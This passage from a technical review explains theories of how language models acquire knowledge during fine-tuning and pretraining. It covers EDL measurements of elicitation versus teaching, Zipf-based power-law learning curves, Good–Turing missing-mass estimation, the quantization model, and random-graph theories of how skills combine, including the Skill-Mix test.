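Donoway and colleagues model elicitation differently, using a toy model they call hypothesis collapse. The network begins with several equally plausible rules for answering. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", for example, it could reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of them correct in some sense. One training example shows which kind of reply the task requires, so the network is uncertain only on that first example. Total EDL then stays equal to the loss on the first example, and EDL per example falls as 1/n from the start.

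Donoway and colleagues overstate how much information one answer can supply. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidate rules, and only one predicts yes while the rest predict no. A yes supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule, while a no supplies 0.19 bits and eliminates one candidate. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes supply 0.54 bits on average. A particular yes-or-no answer can therefore supply more than one bit, but the average cannot exceed one. The paper states that the average information about the rule (its mutual information with the answer) can be large even when the answer has little entropy (average uncertainty), which contradicts a basic theorem of information theory. The error does little damage to the idea of elicitation by a single example, because the answers used in fine-tuning often run to many words and can carry many bits.

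Prior knowledge also affects the two toy models differently. If a network already knows 900 of the 1,000 birthplaces before fine-tuning, the coupon-collector formula applies only to the other 100, and total EDL levels off at 400 bits instead of 4,000. Each missing person still appears in only one sentence in a thousand, so EDL per example rises until 1,790 draws, as before. This partial knowledge lowers the curve without changing its shape. For EDL per example to fall instead of rise, prior learning has to change what remains to be learned, for instance by leaving a single missing piece that every example shows.

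### The fine-tuning experiments

In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues previewed experiments from a companion paper. They had fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on tasks involving arithmetic and reasoning. As the dataset grew, EDL per answer token fell steadily in the cases they class as elicitation but rose at first in those they class as teaching.

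In one of the two control experiments, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell to near zero. This rules out EDL merely reflecting the effort of training. It does not distinguish collecting from other ways of learning, because shuffling removes every kind of pattern a network could use.

The other control is the strongest evidence in the preview. The researchers taught a network a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then fine-tuned it on a task that it would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. This reduced the task's information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100 and made EDL per example fall instead of rise. Because the researchers changed the network's prior knowledge themselves, the result supports a causal link between that knowledge and the shape of the curve. The result also goes beyond what the coupon-collector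 model predicts for a network that starts with part of its collection. Plausibly, a network that could already multiply only had to learn that the task called for multiplication, which every example showed.

The companion is very probably *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure and reports the same contrast between elicitation and teaching. It adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following to the tasks tested. Its abstract reports that in many cases of elicitation, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. These findings agree with the preview, but the numerical thresholds given here come only from the preview, which includes no dataset sizes or margins of error.

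None of these results shows that networks collect equally common concepts one by one, and Donoway and colleagues do not claim that they do. They simplified their toy models to make the algebra easier, and they acknowledge that real learning involves more complicated coverage and mixes format with capability. In both regimes, the experiments test how much information a network needs and roughly how that amount changes with the size of the dataset. A test of the coupon-collector model would have to vary the number of concepts and check whether the peak stays at 1.79 draws per concept.

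### How many trained parameters the information needs

Researchers can also use EDL to estimate how many parameters a fine-tuning run must adjust. A common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The preview reports that adapters perform markedly worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching.

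The teaching threshold is about the size we would expect if adapters run out of storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter. The elicitation threshold is 40 to 400 times lower, so a lack of storage is unlikely to explain it. The paper also points out that an adapter can affect the output only through the frozen network. This may limit what the adapter can change long before it is full. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds open.

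EDL can also exceed the number of bits the network stores. If a network needed ten exposures to learn each birthplace and improved only at the tenth, each fact would add 4 bits to EDL ten times. In single-pass training, EDL would level off at 40,000 bits, although the answer key contains only 4,000. The paper similarly notes that a network trained with a smaller learning rate accumulates a larger summed loss before reaching the same final performance. EDL thus includes the inefficiency of the training method, so two values are comparable only if the method is the same.

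A more direct way to limit the information is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) does this with randomly chosen parameters. Training only 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The curve's horizontal axis counts parameters rather than examples, so it doesn't show how many examples a network needs. The counts are upper limits on how many parameters are needed, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same with fewer.

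*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained just 13 of the roughly 8 billion parameters in a Qwen2.5 model and reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The 13 values occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store at most 52 of the invented birthplaces. It is hard to see how such a small change could contain the ability to solve word problems, so most of that ability must have been in the network already.

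This result depended on reinforcement learning, in which the network generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers supplied in advance, Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL only for supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning for later work. In a safety evaluation, an EDL measurement can overstate how much information it takes to bring out a hidden ability, because another training method may need far less.

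## The power-law account: common concepts first, rare ones late

The coupon-collector model makes every concept equally common, and natural text does not. A Zipf distribution comes closer. In it, the concept of rank k, counting from the most common, has weight

p_k = c × k^(−(1 + α)).

The positive number α sets how quickly the weights fall with rank, and c makes them add up to 1. Suppose the birthplace task has an unlimited number of people and α is 0.4, which makes c about 0.32. The most famous person appears in 32% of all sentences, the tenth in 1.3%, and the thousandth in about one sentence out of 49,000. The most famous person therefore appears almost as soon as training starts, while the thousandth may not appear until the network has trained for a very long time.

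### How unequal weights produce a power law

Marcus Hutter worked out the resulting learning curve in *Learning Curve Theory*. His learner is a lookup table, not a neural network. It stores the label of every item it has seen, recalls the label when the item returns, and errs only on new items. A test question concerns concept k with probability p_k, and the first n draws have all missed that concept with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The expected error is therefore

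E_n = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n,

where the sum runs over all concepts. With equal weights this is the exponential curve of the coupon-collector model. With unequal weights, each concept still has its own exponential, but the rates differ, and the common concepts drop out of the sum long before the rare ones.

The exponent follows from three short steps. After n draws, a concept with a weight well above 1/n has almost certainly appeared, and one with a weight well below 1/n almost certainly has not. The boundary lies at the rank k* where p_k equals 1/n, so k* = (cn)^(1/(1 + α)). The concepts beyond that rank have a combined weight of about (c/α) × k*^(−α). Substituting for k* gives an error proportional to

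n^(−β), with β = α/(1 + α).

For α = 0.4, β is 0.286. After 1,000 draws the boundary lies near rank 62, and the people beyond it account for about 15% of all sentences. Hutter integrates over all ranks instead of using a sharp boundary, which gives a more accurate figure of 14%. The integral also gives the constant in front of n^(−β), which is almost exactly 1 for these weights. The excess test loss after n draws is therefore close to Δ × n^(−0.286), where Δ is the loss on an unlearned concept.

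Hutter also tried other distributions. Weights that fall exponentially with rank give a power law with an exponent of 1, which is steeper than in most experiments with neural networks. Whenever infinitely many concepts have positive weight, the error keeps returning to order 1/n or higher, however fast the weights fall. So we can infer little about the data from a power law alone, but a small exponent suggests a heavy tail of rare concepts. Random label errors have little effect on this. The learner then has to average several labels for each item, which adds a term of order 1/n to the squared loss but does not change the slower Zipf term.

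### The cost of halving the loss

Under equal weights, each halving of the excess loss takes a fixed number of additional draws, but under Zipf weights each halving requires multiplying the total number of draws by 2^((1 + α)/α), which is about 11 for α = 0.4. The table compares the equal-weight birthplace task with its Zipf version.

| Excess loss remaining | Draws, 1,000 equal concepts | Draws, Zipf weights with α = 0.4 |
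|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 | 11 |
| 25% | 1,390 | 130 |
| 12.5% | 2,080 | 1,450 |
| 6.25% | 2,770 | 16,400 |
| 3.1% | 3,470 | 185,000 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 10 million |

The Zipf learner is ahead for roughly the first 2,200 draws because a few famous people make up so much of the test. After that it falls behind, and no reasonable amount of data closes the gap. It still encounters new people, but each one matters less to the average than the one before. The expected number of different people seen grows as n^(1/(1 + α)), from about 195 after 1,000 draws to about 1,000 after 10,000.

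*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) estimates the Zipf exponent, 1 + α, at 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.30), based on 65,026 scholarly concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. If a network learned each concept the first time it appeared, and concepts appeared in these proportions, halving the excess loss would take about 41 times as much data. This multiplier is sensitive to small errors in the exponent, ranging from about 94 at the low end of the confidence interval to about 20 at the high end. The paper also finds that the local exponent varies from about 1 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among niche topics. No single power law therefore describes the whole distribution, and the loss should fall more steeply once the network reaches the niche topics.

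A power law can also arise without Zipf weights. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which the loss followed a power law even though the synthetic data, such as random walks on graphs, contained no explicit power law. So a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for this account unless someone has measured the concept weights separately.

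### Where the fit holds and where it fails

Hutter checked his formula on simulated items with α = 1 and α = 0.1, for which it predicts exponents of 0.5 and 0.091. The fitted exponents were close to these predictions, and the fitted lines matched the curves except at very small n. The approximation holds only once the most common item has been drawn about twice on average, which takes around 4 draws for α = 1 and 30 for α = 0.1. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the formula applies to neural networks, because the learner was the lookup table itself.

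He then used real word frequencies, taken from the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files for data compression. The task was to classify words by any fixed criterion, since the learning curve depends only on how often each word occurs. A power law fitted to the first 1,000 draws described the error over that range reasonably well, but after that the true error fell faster than the fitted line.

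The error stops following a power law because the list of words is finite. More than half of the words occur only once, so they share the lowest frequency, θ_min. As with any finite list of concepts, the error eventually shrinks exponentially, as e^(−θ_min × n). The departure from the power law is partly an artefact of the method, which treats the word counts in one sample as the true probabilities, so words missing from the sample can never appear. A longer stretch of the book would presumably have kept adding new words.

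The theory also has difficulty with word frequencies in ordinary text, which are roughly proportional to 1/k, so that α is close to 0. At α = 0 the formula gives β = 0, or no learning at all, and weights of 1/k over an unlimited list do not have a finite sum. The simple Zipf law must therefore break down at some rank, which the theory does not determine. For this book, the exponent came from fitting the learning curve, not from the word frequencies.

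### Estimating the unseen from what has appeared once

Hutter's E_n is the expected missing mass, the probability that the next draw shows something new. He notes that the statistician Anne Chao used an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. Her problem was the reverse of his, since a biologist has a sample and does not know the true frequencies. A researcher with a large training set is in the same position as the biologist, because nobody can list the frequencies of all the concepts in natural text.

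The standard way to estimate the probability that the next draw is something new is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of draws. Suppose 20 sentences mention Anna eight times, Ben four times, Carla three times, David twice, and Eva, Farid and Greta once each. Three people have appeared once, so the estimated probability that the next sentence is about someone new is 3/20, or 15%. If an unlearned birthplace adds 4 bits of loss and one exposure is enough to learn it, the predicted test loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 bits.

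The estimate works because concept k appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1). Summing this over all concepts and dividing by n gives Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore almost unbiased for any weights and any K, as long as the draws are independent.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good–Turing estimate has a mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for the least favourable distribution. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points. For the 20 sentences, the same formula gives 17 points, which is more than the estimate itself. The missing mass varies little from one sample to another. According to bounds collected in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that it exceeds its average by ε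 or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For ε = 0.03 and 10,000 draws, that is about one in 8,000.

The estimate can have a small absolute error but a large relative error. In the equal-weight birthplace task, everyone has been seen after 10,000 draws in 96% of runs. In most of the remaining runs, exactly one person is missing, so the true missing mass is 0.001. The expected number of people seen exactly once is 0.45, so the estimate is usually either zero or 0.0001, whether or not somebody is missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, so some assumption about the tail is necessary. A Zipf tail is a favourable case because the number of items seen once keeps growing. With α = 0.4, that number is about 139 after 1,000 draws and 720 after 10,000.

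The estimate can be used to test theories of learning without any assumption about the weights. If a network learns each concept from one exposure, its excess loss should equal Δ times the share of draws whose concept appeared only once. A higher loss would suggest that one exposure is not enough, or that the network forgets. The test requires deciding what counts as the same concept, which is easy for invented birthplaces but hard for natural text.

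### The quantization model

Hutter's account has no network in it, and so no limit on memory. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, add one. They call a concept a *quantum*, by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy, and make three hypotheses about quanta:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, each of which a network has either learned or not.
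2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness.
3. The frequencies with which prediction requires the different quanta follow a power law, with weights proportional to k^(−(1 + α)).

They also assume that each example depends on at most one quantum and that every quantum saves the same loss on the examples that need it. If the network has learned the first j quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined weight of the rest, and therefore to j^(−α). How the loss falls with the resources then depends on how j grows with them.

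Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Doubling the parameters then doubles j, so the excess loss falls with network size with exponent α. For data, they assume that the network learns a quantum once the training set contains m examples that use it, where m is the threshold from the earlier sections. A training set of n examples contains about n × p_k examples of quantum k. Setting this equal to m shows that the rank of the last quantum learned is proportional to (n/m)^(1/(1 + α)), so the excess loss falls with exponent α/(1 + α), as in Hutter's model.

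Data should thus always be the less efficient resource. With α = 0.4, halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters but 11.3 times as many examples, provided the other resource is plentiful. This is because a new parameter is equally useful for any quantum, whatever its rank, whereas most new examples repeat quanta that the network already has. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that further passes over the same text do not create new rare skills, so the number of learned quanta depends jointly on network size and the amount of distinct data. It acknowledges that the separate derivations for these two factors do not determine a unique formula that combines them.

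The model also predicts a curve for a single pass through the data, where the limit is the speed of training. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent is again α/(1 + α). This result rests on an assumption about gradients rather than on sampling.

Michaud and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the assumption that each quantum, once learned, reduces the loss by the same amount on the samples that need it. In one variant, a network that has not learned a quantum can predict the answer only from how common it is, so the loss is higher on samples that need rarer quanta. The excess loss is then multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of j, and the curve only approximates a power law until j is very large.

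Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, points out that Hutter and Michaud et al. both analyse, in different vocabulary, what he had earlier called the Santa Fe process. Each item of text in that process pairs a number k, drawn from a Zipf distribution, with a bit permanently attached to k. The bit is unpredictable the first time k appears and certain afterwards. Dębowski's own proofs cover a wider class of sources. He starts from Zipf's law and derives the growth of vocabulary, then the growth of information in longer texts, and finally the loss curve, so the power law does not depend on every detail of the toy model.

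### What a threshold of several exposures costs

Requiring several exposures to learn a concept turned the exponential curve of the coupon-collector model into an S-shaped one, but it does not change the exponent of a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any fixed threshold m, assuming that concepts are independent and have Zipf weights. At any given n, the threshold moves the boundary between learned and unlearned concepts toward the more common ones, but the boundary still advances at the same rate.

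However, with α = 0.4, raising the threshold from one to ten makes the excess loss about 2.1 times as high, and removing that difference takes about 14 times as much data. Under equal weights, cutting the loss to 1% takes about four times as much data with a threshold of ten as with a threshold of one. The increase is larger under Zipf weights because, at any point in training, many concepts have appeared only once or twice.

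In Zou and colleagues' coverage formula, the transition zone at the boundary moves outwards as the data grow but keeps the same relative width, although they describe the boundary as a sharp frontier and say this width shrinks to nothing. With α = 0.4 and a threshold of one, the rank at which a concept has a 10% chance of having appeared is about nine times the rank at which it has a 90% chance, whatever the value of n. The exponent is unaffected because the whole pattern stretches in proportion, but even an ideal collector learns concepts only roughly in order of frequency.

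### Five hundred parity problems

To see whether real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task with known concepts and known frequencies. It consists of 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to indicate the subtask, followed by 100 random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask accounts for about 35% of the examples and the rarest for about one in 17,400.

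A network cannot learn such a subtask from a single example. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and each answer supplies at most one bit of information, so even a perfect learner needs about 18 examples to be sure which three are right. The experiment therefore tests the threshold version of the theory.

The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer. To study the effect of data, they used training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and a network large enough that capacity did not matter. They made several passes over each set and recorded the lowest test loss. To study the effect of network size, they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and supplied fresh examples throughout training.

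The average loss followed an approximate power law in the number of parameters, training steps and examples. The loss on each subtask, however, stayed flat and then dropped sharply, and the networks mastered the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The smooth overall curve was an average of hundreds of these drops, which happened at different times. This result, the clearest of the experiment, shows that gradient-trained networks can produce a power law by the mechanism the theory describes.

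The exponents agreed less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They found that rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected, with the number of steps proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1). In the model, this correction raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap. For data, the measured exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. The researchers suspect this happened because their stopping rule ended some runs before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they counted all the subtasks that the networks eventually learned, the number grew with the data roughly as predicted.

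The finite list of subtasks probably contributes to both discrepancies. The theory assumes an endless tail of rare quanta, but here the list ends at 500. When a network goes from learning the 10 most common subtasks to the 100 most common, the loss should fall by a factor of about 2.5 with an endless tail, but by about 4 with 500 subtasks. This truncation steepens the loss curve without changing the number of subtasks learned, and its effect is stronger for small α, because more of the weight would have been beyond the cut-off. Both features match the data experiments. Truncation cannot be the full explanation, because the exponent for network size was below the prediction at small α, and truncation raises it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may also affect how well it trains.

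The experiment is a proof of concept, as its designers say. They built the separate subtasks and the Zipf weights into the data, so the experiment does not show whether natural text has either.

### How a power law changes the EDL test

EDL should also behave differently when concepts have unequal weights. Donoway and colleagues use a model of teaching with equal weights to explain why EDL per example rises in teaching and falls in elicitation. Putting Hutter's curve into their definition of EDL gives a different result. Neither paper does this, so the derivation that follows is new and unpublished.

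In a single pass through the data, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss. When the loss falls as n^(−β), Hutter shows that the average over the first n examples falls with the same exponent and is 1/(1 − β) times the current value. The difference between the two is β/(1 − β) times the current value, and β/(1 − β) is simply α. Hence

EDL per example ≈ α × Δ × E_n,

which is proportional to n^(−β). There is no hump near the end of the collection, because the collection has no end.

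The formula does not hold for the first few examples, since EDL per example has to start low. In an exact calculation for the birthplace task with α = 0.4, EDL per example rises to about 0.74 bits at six examples, then falls to 0.41 bits at 100 examples, 0.22 at 1,000 and 0.12 at 10,000. An experiment whose smallest training set had ten examples would show only the decline. Judging by the shape of the curve alone, a researcher could mistake this for elicitation, even though the network knew none of the birthplaces before training.

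Two other measurements could prevent the mistake. The first is how quickly EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. In Donoway and colleagues' model of elicitation, one example provides all the information needed, so ten times as much data cuts EDL per example to a tenth. In the Zipf task, the same increase cuts it only roughly in half. The second measurement, total EDL, is even more informative, because it stays constant in the elicitation model but grows in the Zipf task from about 41 bits at 100 examples to 1,150 at 10,000. Real elicitation may be less abrupt than the toy model, which would make the slopes harder to tell apart, but a total that keeps climbing into the thousands of bits is difficult to explain as the selection of an existing ability.

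The early rise can return if the network needs several exposures to learn a concept. If it learns nothing about a concept until exposure number m, total EDL is approximately mΔ times the number of concepts that have appeared more than m times. Setting m = 1 gives the earlier rule that a concept counts from its second appearance. EDL therefore stays near zero until the most common concept has passed the threshold, which takes about m/p_1 draws. With α = 0.4 and m = 10, this takes about 31 draws, and EDL per example then climbs to about 0.8 bits near 50 examples before slowly declining. With m = 100, the rise lasts for several hundred examples.

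The rise is visible only if the smallest training set in the experiment is too small to teach even the most common concept, that is, smaller than about m/p_1. The rise can also appear without any threshold if no single concept is very common, because p_1 is then small and the first repeats come late.

Donoway and colleagues observed an early rise in the cases they class as teaching. Unless their smallest datasets contained only a handful of examples, this counts against the idea that those networks were learning concepts of steeply unequal weight on first exposure. The rise is compatible with a network that needs many exposures to learn a concept, with concepts of more equal weight, and with a network that improves a little on every concept at each step.

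## The combination account: skills learned from overlapping examples

A single answer often draws on several skills, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than any training set. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8.25 trillion sets of five. If each training text showed one random set, it would take about 2.5 × 10^14 texts to show every set at least once, by the K ln K rule, where K is the number of sets. Showing every individual skill would take only about 1,500 texts. A network that handles most of the unseen sets cannot have learned them one by one. Theories of combination therefore treat the individual skills as the concepts and are concerned with when a network can use them together.

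### Texts as random sets of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) describe language as a random graph that connects each text to the skills needed to understand it. In the simplest version, every text needs the same number of skills, s, picked independently at random. Multiple-choice questions test whether a network understands a text. In one example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, and the question is who "they" are. Answering it requires some knowledge of councillors and demonstrations as well as grammar.

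Instead of describing training, Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on these questions closely follows the network's excess loss on ordinary text. This is plausible, because a network that misreads a pronoun will probably also mispredict some of the words that follow. They prove only the weaker claim that wherever the excess loss is ε, there is a two-option question that the network answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε). If errors fell only as fast as this square root, halving them would require cutting the excess loss to a quarter rather than to half.

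The combination account also takes the speed of improvement as given, using a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the Chinchilla family of language models. Under this formula, the excess loss roughly halves each time the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

The rest of the argument is a proof. Suppose a network makes errors on a share θ of all texts. The errors could all fall on texts that need a few particular skills, so a low average does not guarantee competence on each skill. But every text also needs s − 1 other random skills, which limits how many skills the errors can affect badly at once. If texts far outnumber skills, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of no more than βθ whenever

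s × D(αβ, α) > H(θ)/θ.

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D(αβ, α) is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how much a coin with probability αβ differs from one with probability α. With eight skills per text and errors on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 31% or less. If 5% of texts have errors, the limit drops to 17%.

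Arora and Goyal extend the result to sets of skills by joining texts into bundles. Two texts with eight skills each contain 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. Once the excess loss has halved, the share of two-text bundles with errors can be no larger than the share of single texts with errors could be before, so pairs of skills have the same guarantee that single skills had. By this reasoning, the size of the sets that a network can handle doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. In their illustration, a network proficient in 10,000 individual skills after 10 billion tokens would be proficient in most sets of eight skills after 10 trillion. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, so the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

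The bundles are a weak point because the two skills in a pair can come from different texts, and the bundle adds no question that requires using them together. This step therefore guarantees only correct answers about both texts, not the ability to use both skills in one passage.

The stronger kind of combination follows from the assumptions. If every text needs several random skills at once, nearly every test text needs a set of skills that never occurred together in training, so a network with low test loss must already be handling new sets. Arora and Goyal assume the low test loss based on the scaling law, and acknowledge that they do not address how training produces it.

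### The Skill-Mix test and its successors

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test for chatbots. They chose 101 language skills that have entries or listings on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each request, the chatbot gets a random topic and a random set of skills, and must write a few sentences on that topic using all of those skills. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of three attempts at each request counted. GPT-4 itself earned full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 52% with four and 36% with five. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat managed 28% with two and none with four.

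In a stricter version, the researchers deducted points when an answer named a skill outright, and they removed the 17 most common skills. The share of GPT-4's answers that earned full marks fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six.

A list of 101 skills has only about 79 million sets of five, so Yu and colleagues could not take it for granted that the sets were new. They estimated how often each combination would occur by chance in RedPajama, an open dataset that stood in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. For the stricter version, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44%, that of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. The expected number of occurrences of five given skills together with a given topic is then at most

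0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 0.07.

Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every five-skill combination that had occurred in its training data, these would account for at most 7 percentage points of its 12% success rate. At least 40% of its successes must therefore have been on new combinations. With six skills, the share is nearly 99%.

The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If sets of five skills occurred together twice as often as independence predicts, the evidence would no longer hold at five skills, though it would still hold at six. The estimate also depends heavily on including the topic. Without it, the same figures allow an average of 31 occurrences for each set of five skills and 0.45 for each set of six, both well above GPT-4's success rates. The calculation therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 combined skills and topics in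 new ways, but it does not establish that the sets of skills themselves were new.

The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat received full marks on 40% of the four-skill requests when it graded its own answers, but on none when GPT-4 graded them. Five human graders disagreed with one another so much that human grading was not obviously better.

Later experiments control what a model has trained on instead of estimating it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trained special input tokens to represent individual skills from Skill-Mix. Each of two target skills had 300 training examples, which combined it with up to two other skills but never with the other target. When a request included both sets of tokens, the model used both skills with high accuracy. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on one target skill did not carry over to the other.

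*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a different result for tasks on digits and records that require applying skills in a given order. When a model had to apply two separately learned skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. Applying the same skills in two successive calls gave 88.2% to 100%. The gap remained when the researchers counted only skills that the model had mastered individually.

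The type of combination may explain the difference, since a metaphor and a red herring can appear side by side in a text, whereas in an ordered task one skill has to work on the result of another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found a related weakness in open models that had to combine skills demonstrated in the prompt. Adding examples of the simple tasks could even worsen performance on the combined task.

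### Recovering skills from mixed texts

When a text needs five skills, what a network can learn from it may depend on which of them the network already has, an issue that does not arise when each example shows one concept. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, study an idealised learner that acquires a skill from a text only if it already has all the other skills the text needs. Suppose one text needs only metaphor, another needs metaphor and irony, and a third needs irony and analogy. The learner acquires metaphor from the first, which lets it acquire irony from the second and then analogy from the third. Decoders for some error-correcting codes fill in missing symbols in the same way, and Liao and colleagues use the mathematics of those codes.

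Let c be the average number of skills per text and R the number of training texts per skill. Each skill then appears in cR texts on average. If a share q of the skills is still unlearned, a text that contains a given skill has no other unlearned skill with probability e^(−cq). When the process stops, q is therefore the largest solution of

q = exp(−cR × e^(−cq)).

If texts need more than about 2.7 skills on average, the solution jumps as the amount of data grows. The table gives the position and size of the jump when the number of skills is very large.

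| Skills per text (c) | Texts per skill at the jump | Skills seen at least once | Skills learned just before | Skills learned just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 96% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 99.7% | 30% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 2.46 | over 99.99% | 23% | over 99.99% |

With five skills per text, the learner has acquired fewer than a quarter of the skills before the jump, even though the average skill has appeared about 12 times. Judged by coverage alone, learning would seem complete. A little more data then sets off a cascade, because each newly learned skill makes other texts usable.

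The cascade has to start with texts that need only one skill. Liao and colleagues assume that the number of skills per text follows a Poisson distribution, so when the average is five, about 3.4% of texts need only one. If every text needed exactly five skills, as in Arora and Goyal's simplest version, this learner would never learn anything. A learner that can learn two new skills from one text would reach its threshold with less than a quarter of the data. Whether there is a jump, and where it occurs, therefore depends on the theory's assumption about how much a network can learn from a single text.

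### When skills join into one cluster

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use the same recovery process but separate concepts from skills. The network recovers concepts from texts, and it acquires a skill once it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts, along with any prerequisite skills. Two skills are directly linked if enough pairs of their concepts appear together in training texts.

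The central assumption is that links carry over. If the training data combine skill A with B and B with C, the network can also combine A with C. A task that needs several skills is then possible whenever a chain of links connects them all. Let d be the average number of direct links per skill. In a random graph, the share γ of skills in the largest connected cluster satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ).

Below one link per skill, the only solution is γ = 0, and the skills form many small groups. Above that threshold, one cluster quickly grows to include most of the skills. All five skills of a random task lie in this cluster with probability γ^5, which gives a lower bound on the success rate.

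| Links per skill (d) | Skills in the largest cluster | Five-skill tasks within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% |

If 1,000 skills have an average of three links each, 1,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs are linked. A network that had practised just this 0.3% of pairs could therefore handle about three-quarters of the 8.25 trillion sets of five skills. This would almost entirely remove the difficulty for plain collecting, but only if the network can combine skills that are linked indirectly, through other skills. Two typical skills in such a sparse cluster are about six links apart, so the network would have to combine them through a long chain of intermediate pairings.

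*When Skills Fail to Compose* gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on particular pairs of skills until it reached 90.4% accuracy on those pairs. Its accuracy was 10.4% on pairs whose first skill they had left out of this training. This shows that practice at combining some skills need not produce a general ability to combine skills, though a direct test of the assumption would require training a model on A with B and B with C, then testing it on A with C.

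The two graph theories also differ on how performance improves. Arora and Goyal's guarantee gets better gradually as the loss falls, while Nayak and Varshney predict a sharp rise once the model passes a critical size. They predict this sharp rise for tasks whose skills all have the same level of difficulty. If a task mixes nearby levels, many thresholds average into a smoother curve. If the levels are widely separated, performance rises several times, with plateaus in between. By this reasoning, a plateau in test scores could precede another jump. However, Nayak and Varshney chose the mixture of levels in their example for illustration, so the example does not show that plateaus on real benchmarks have this cause.

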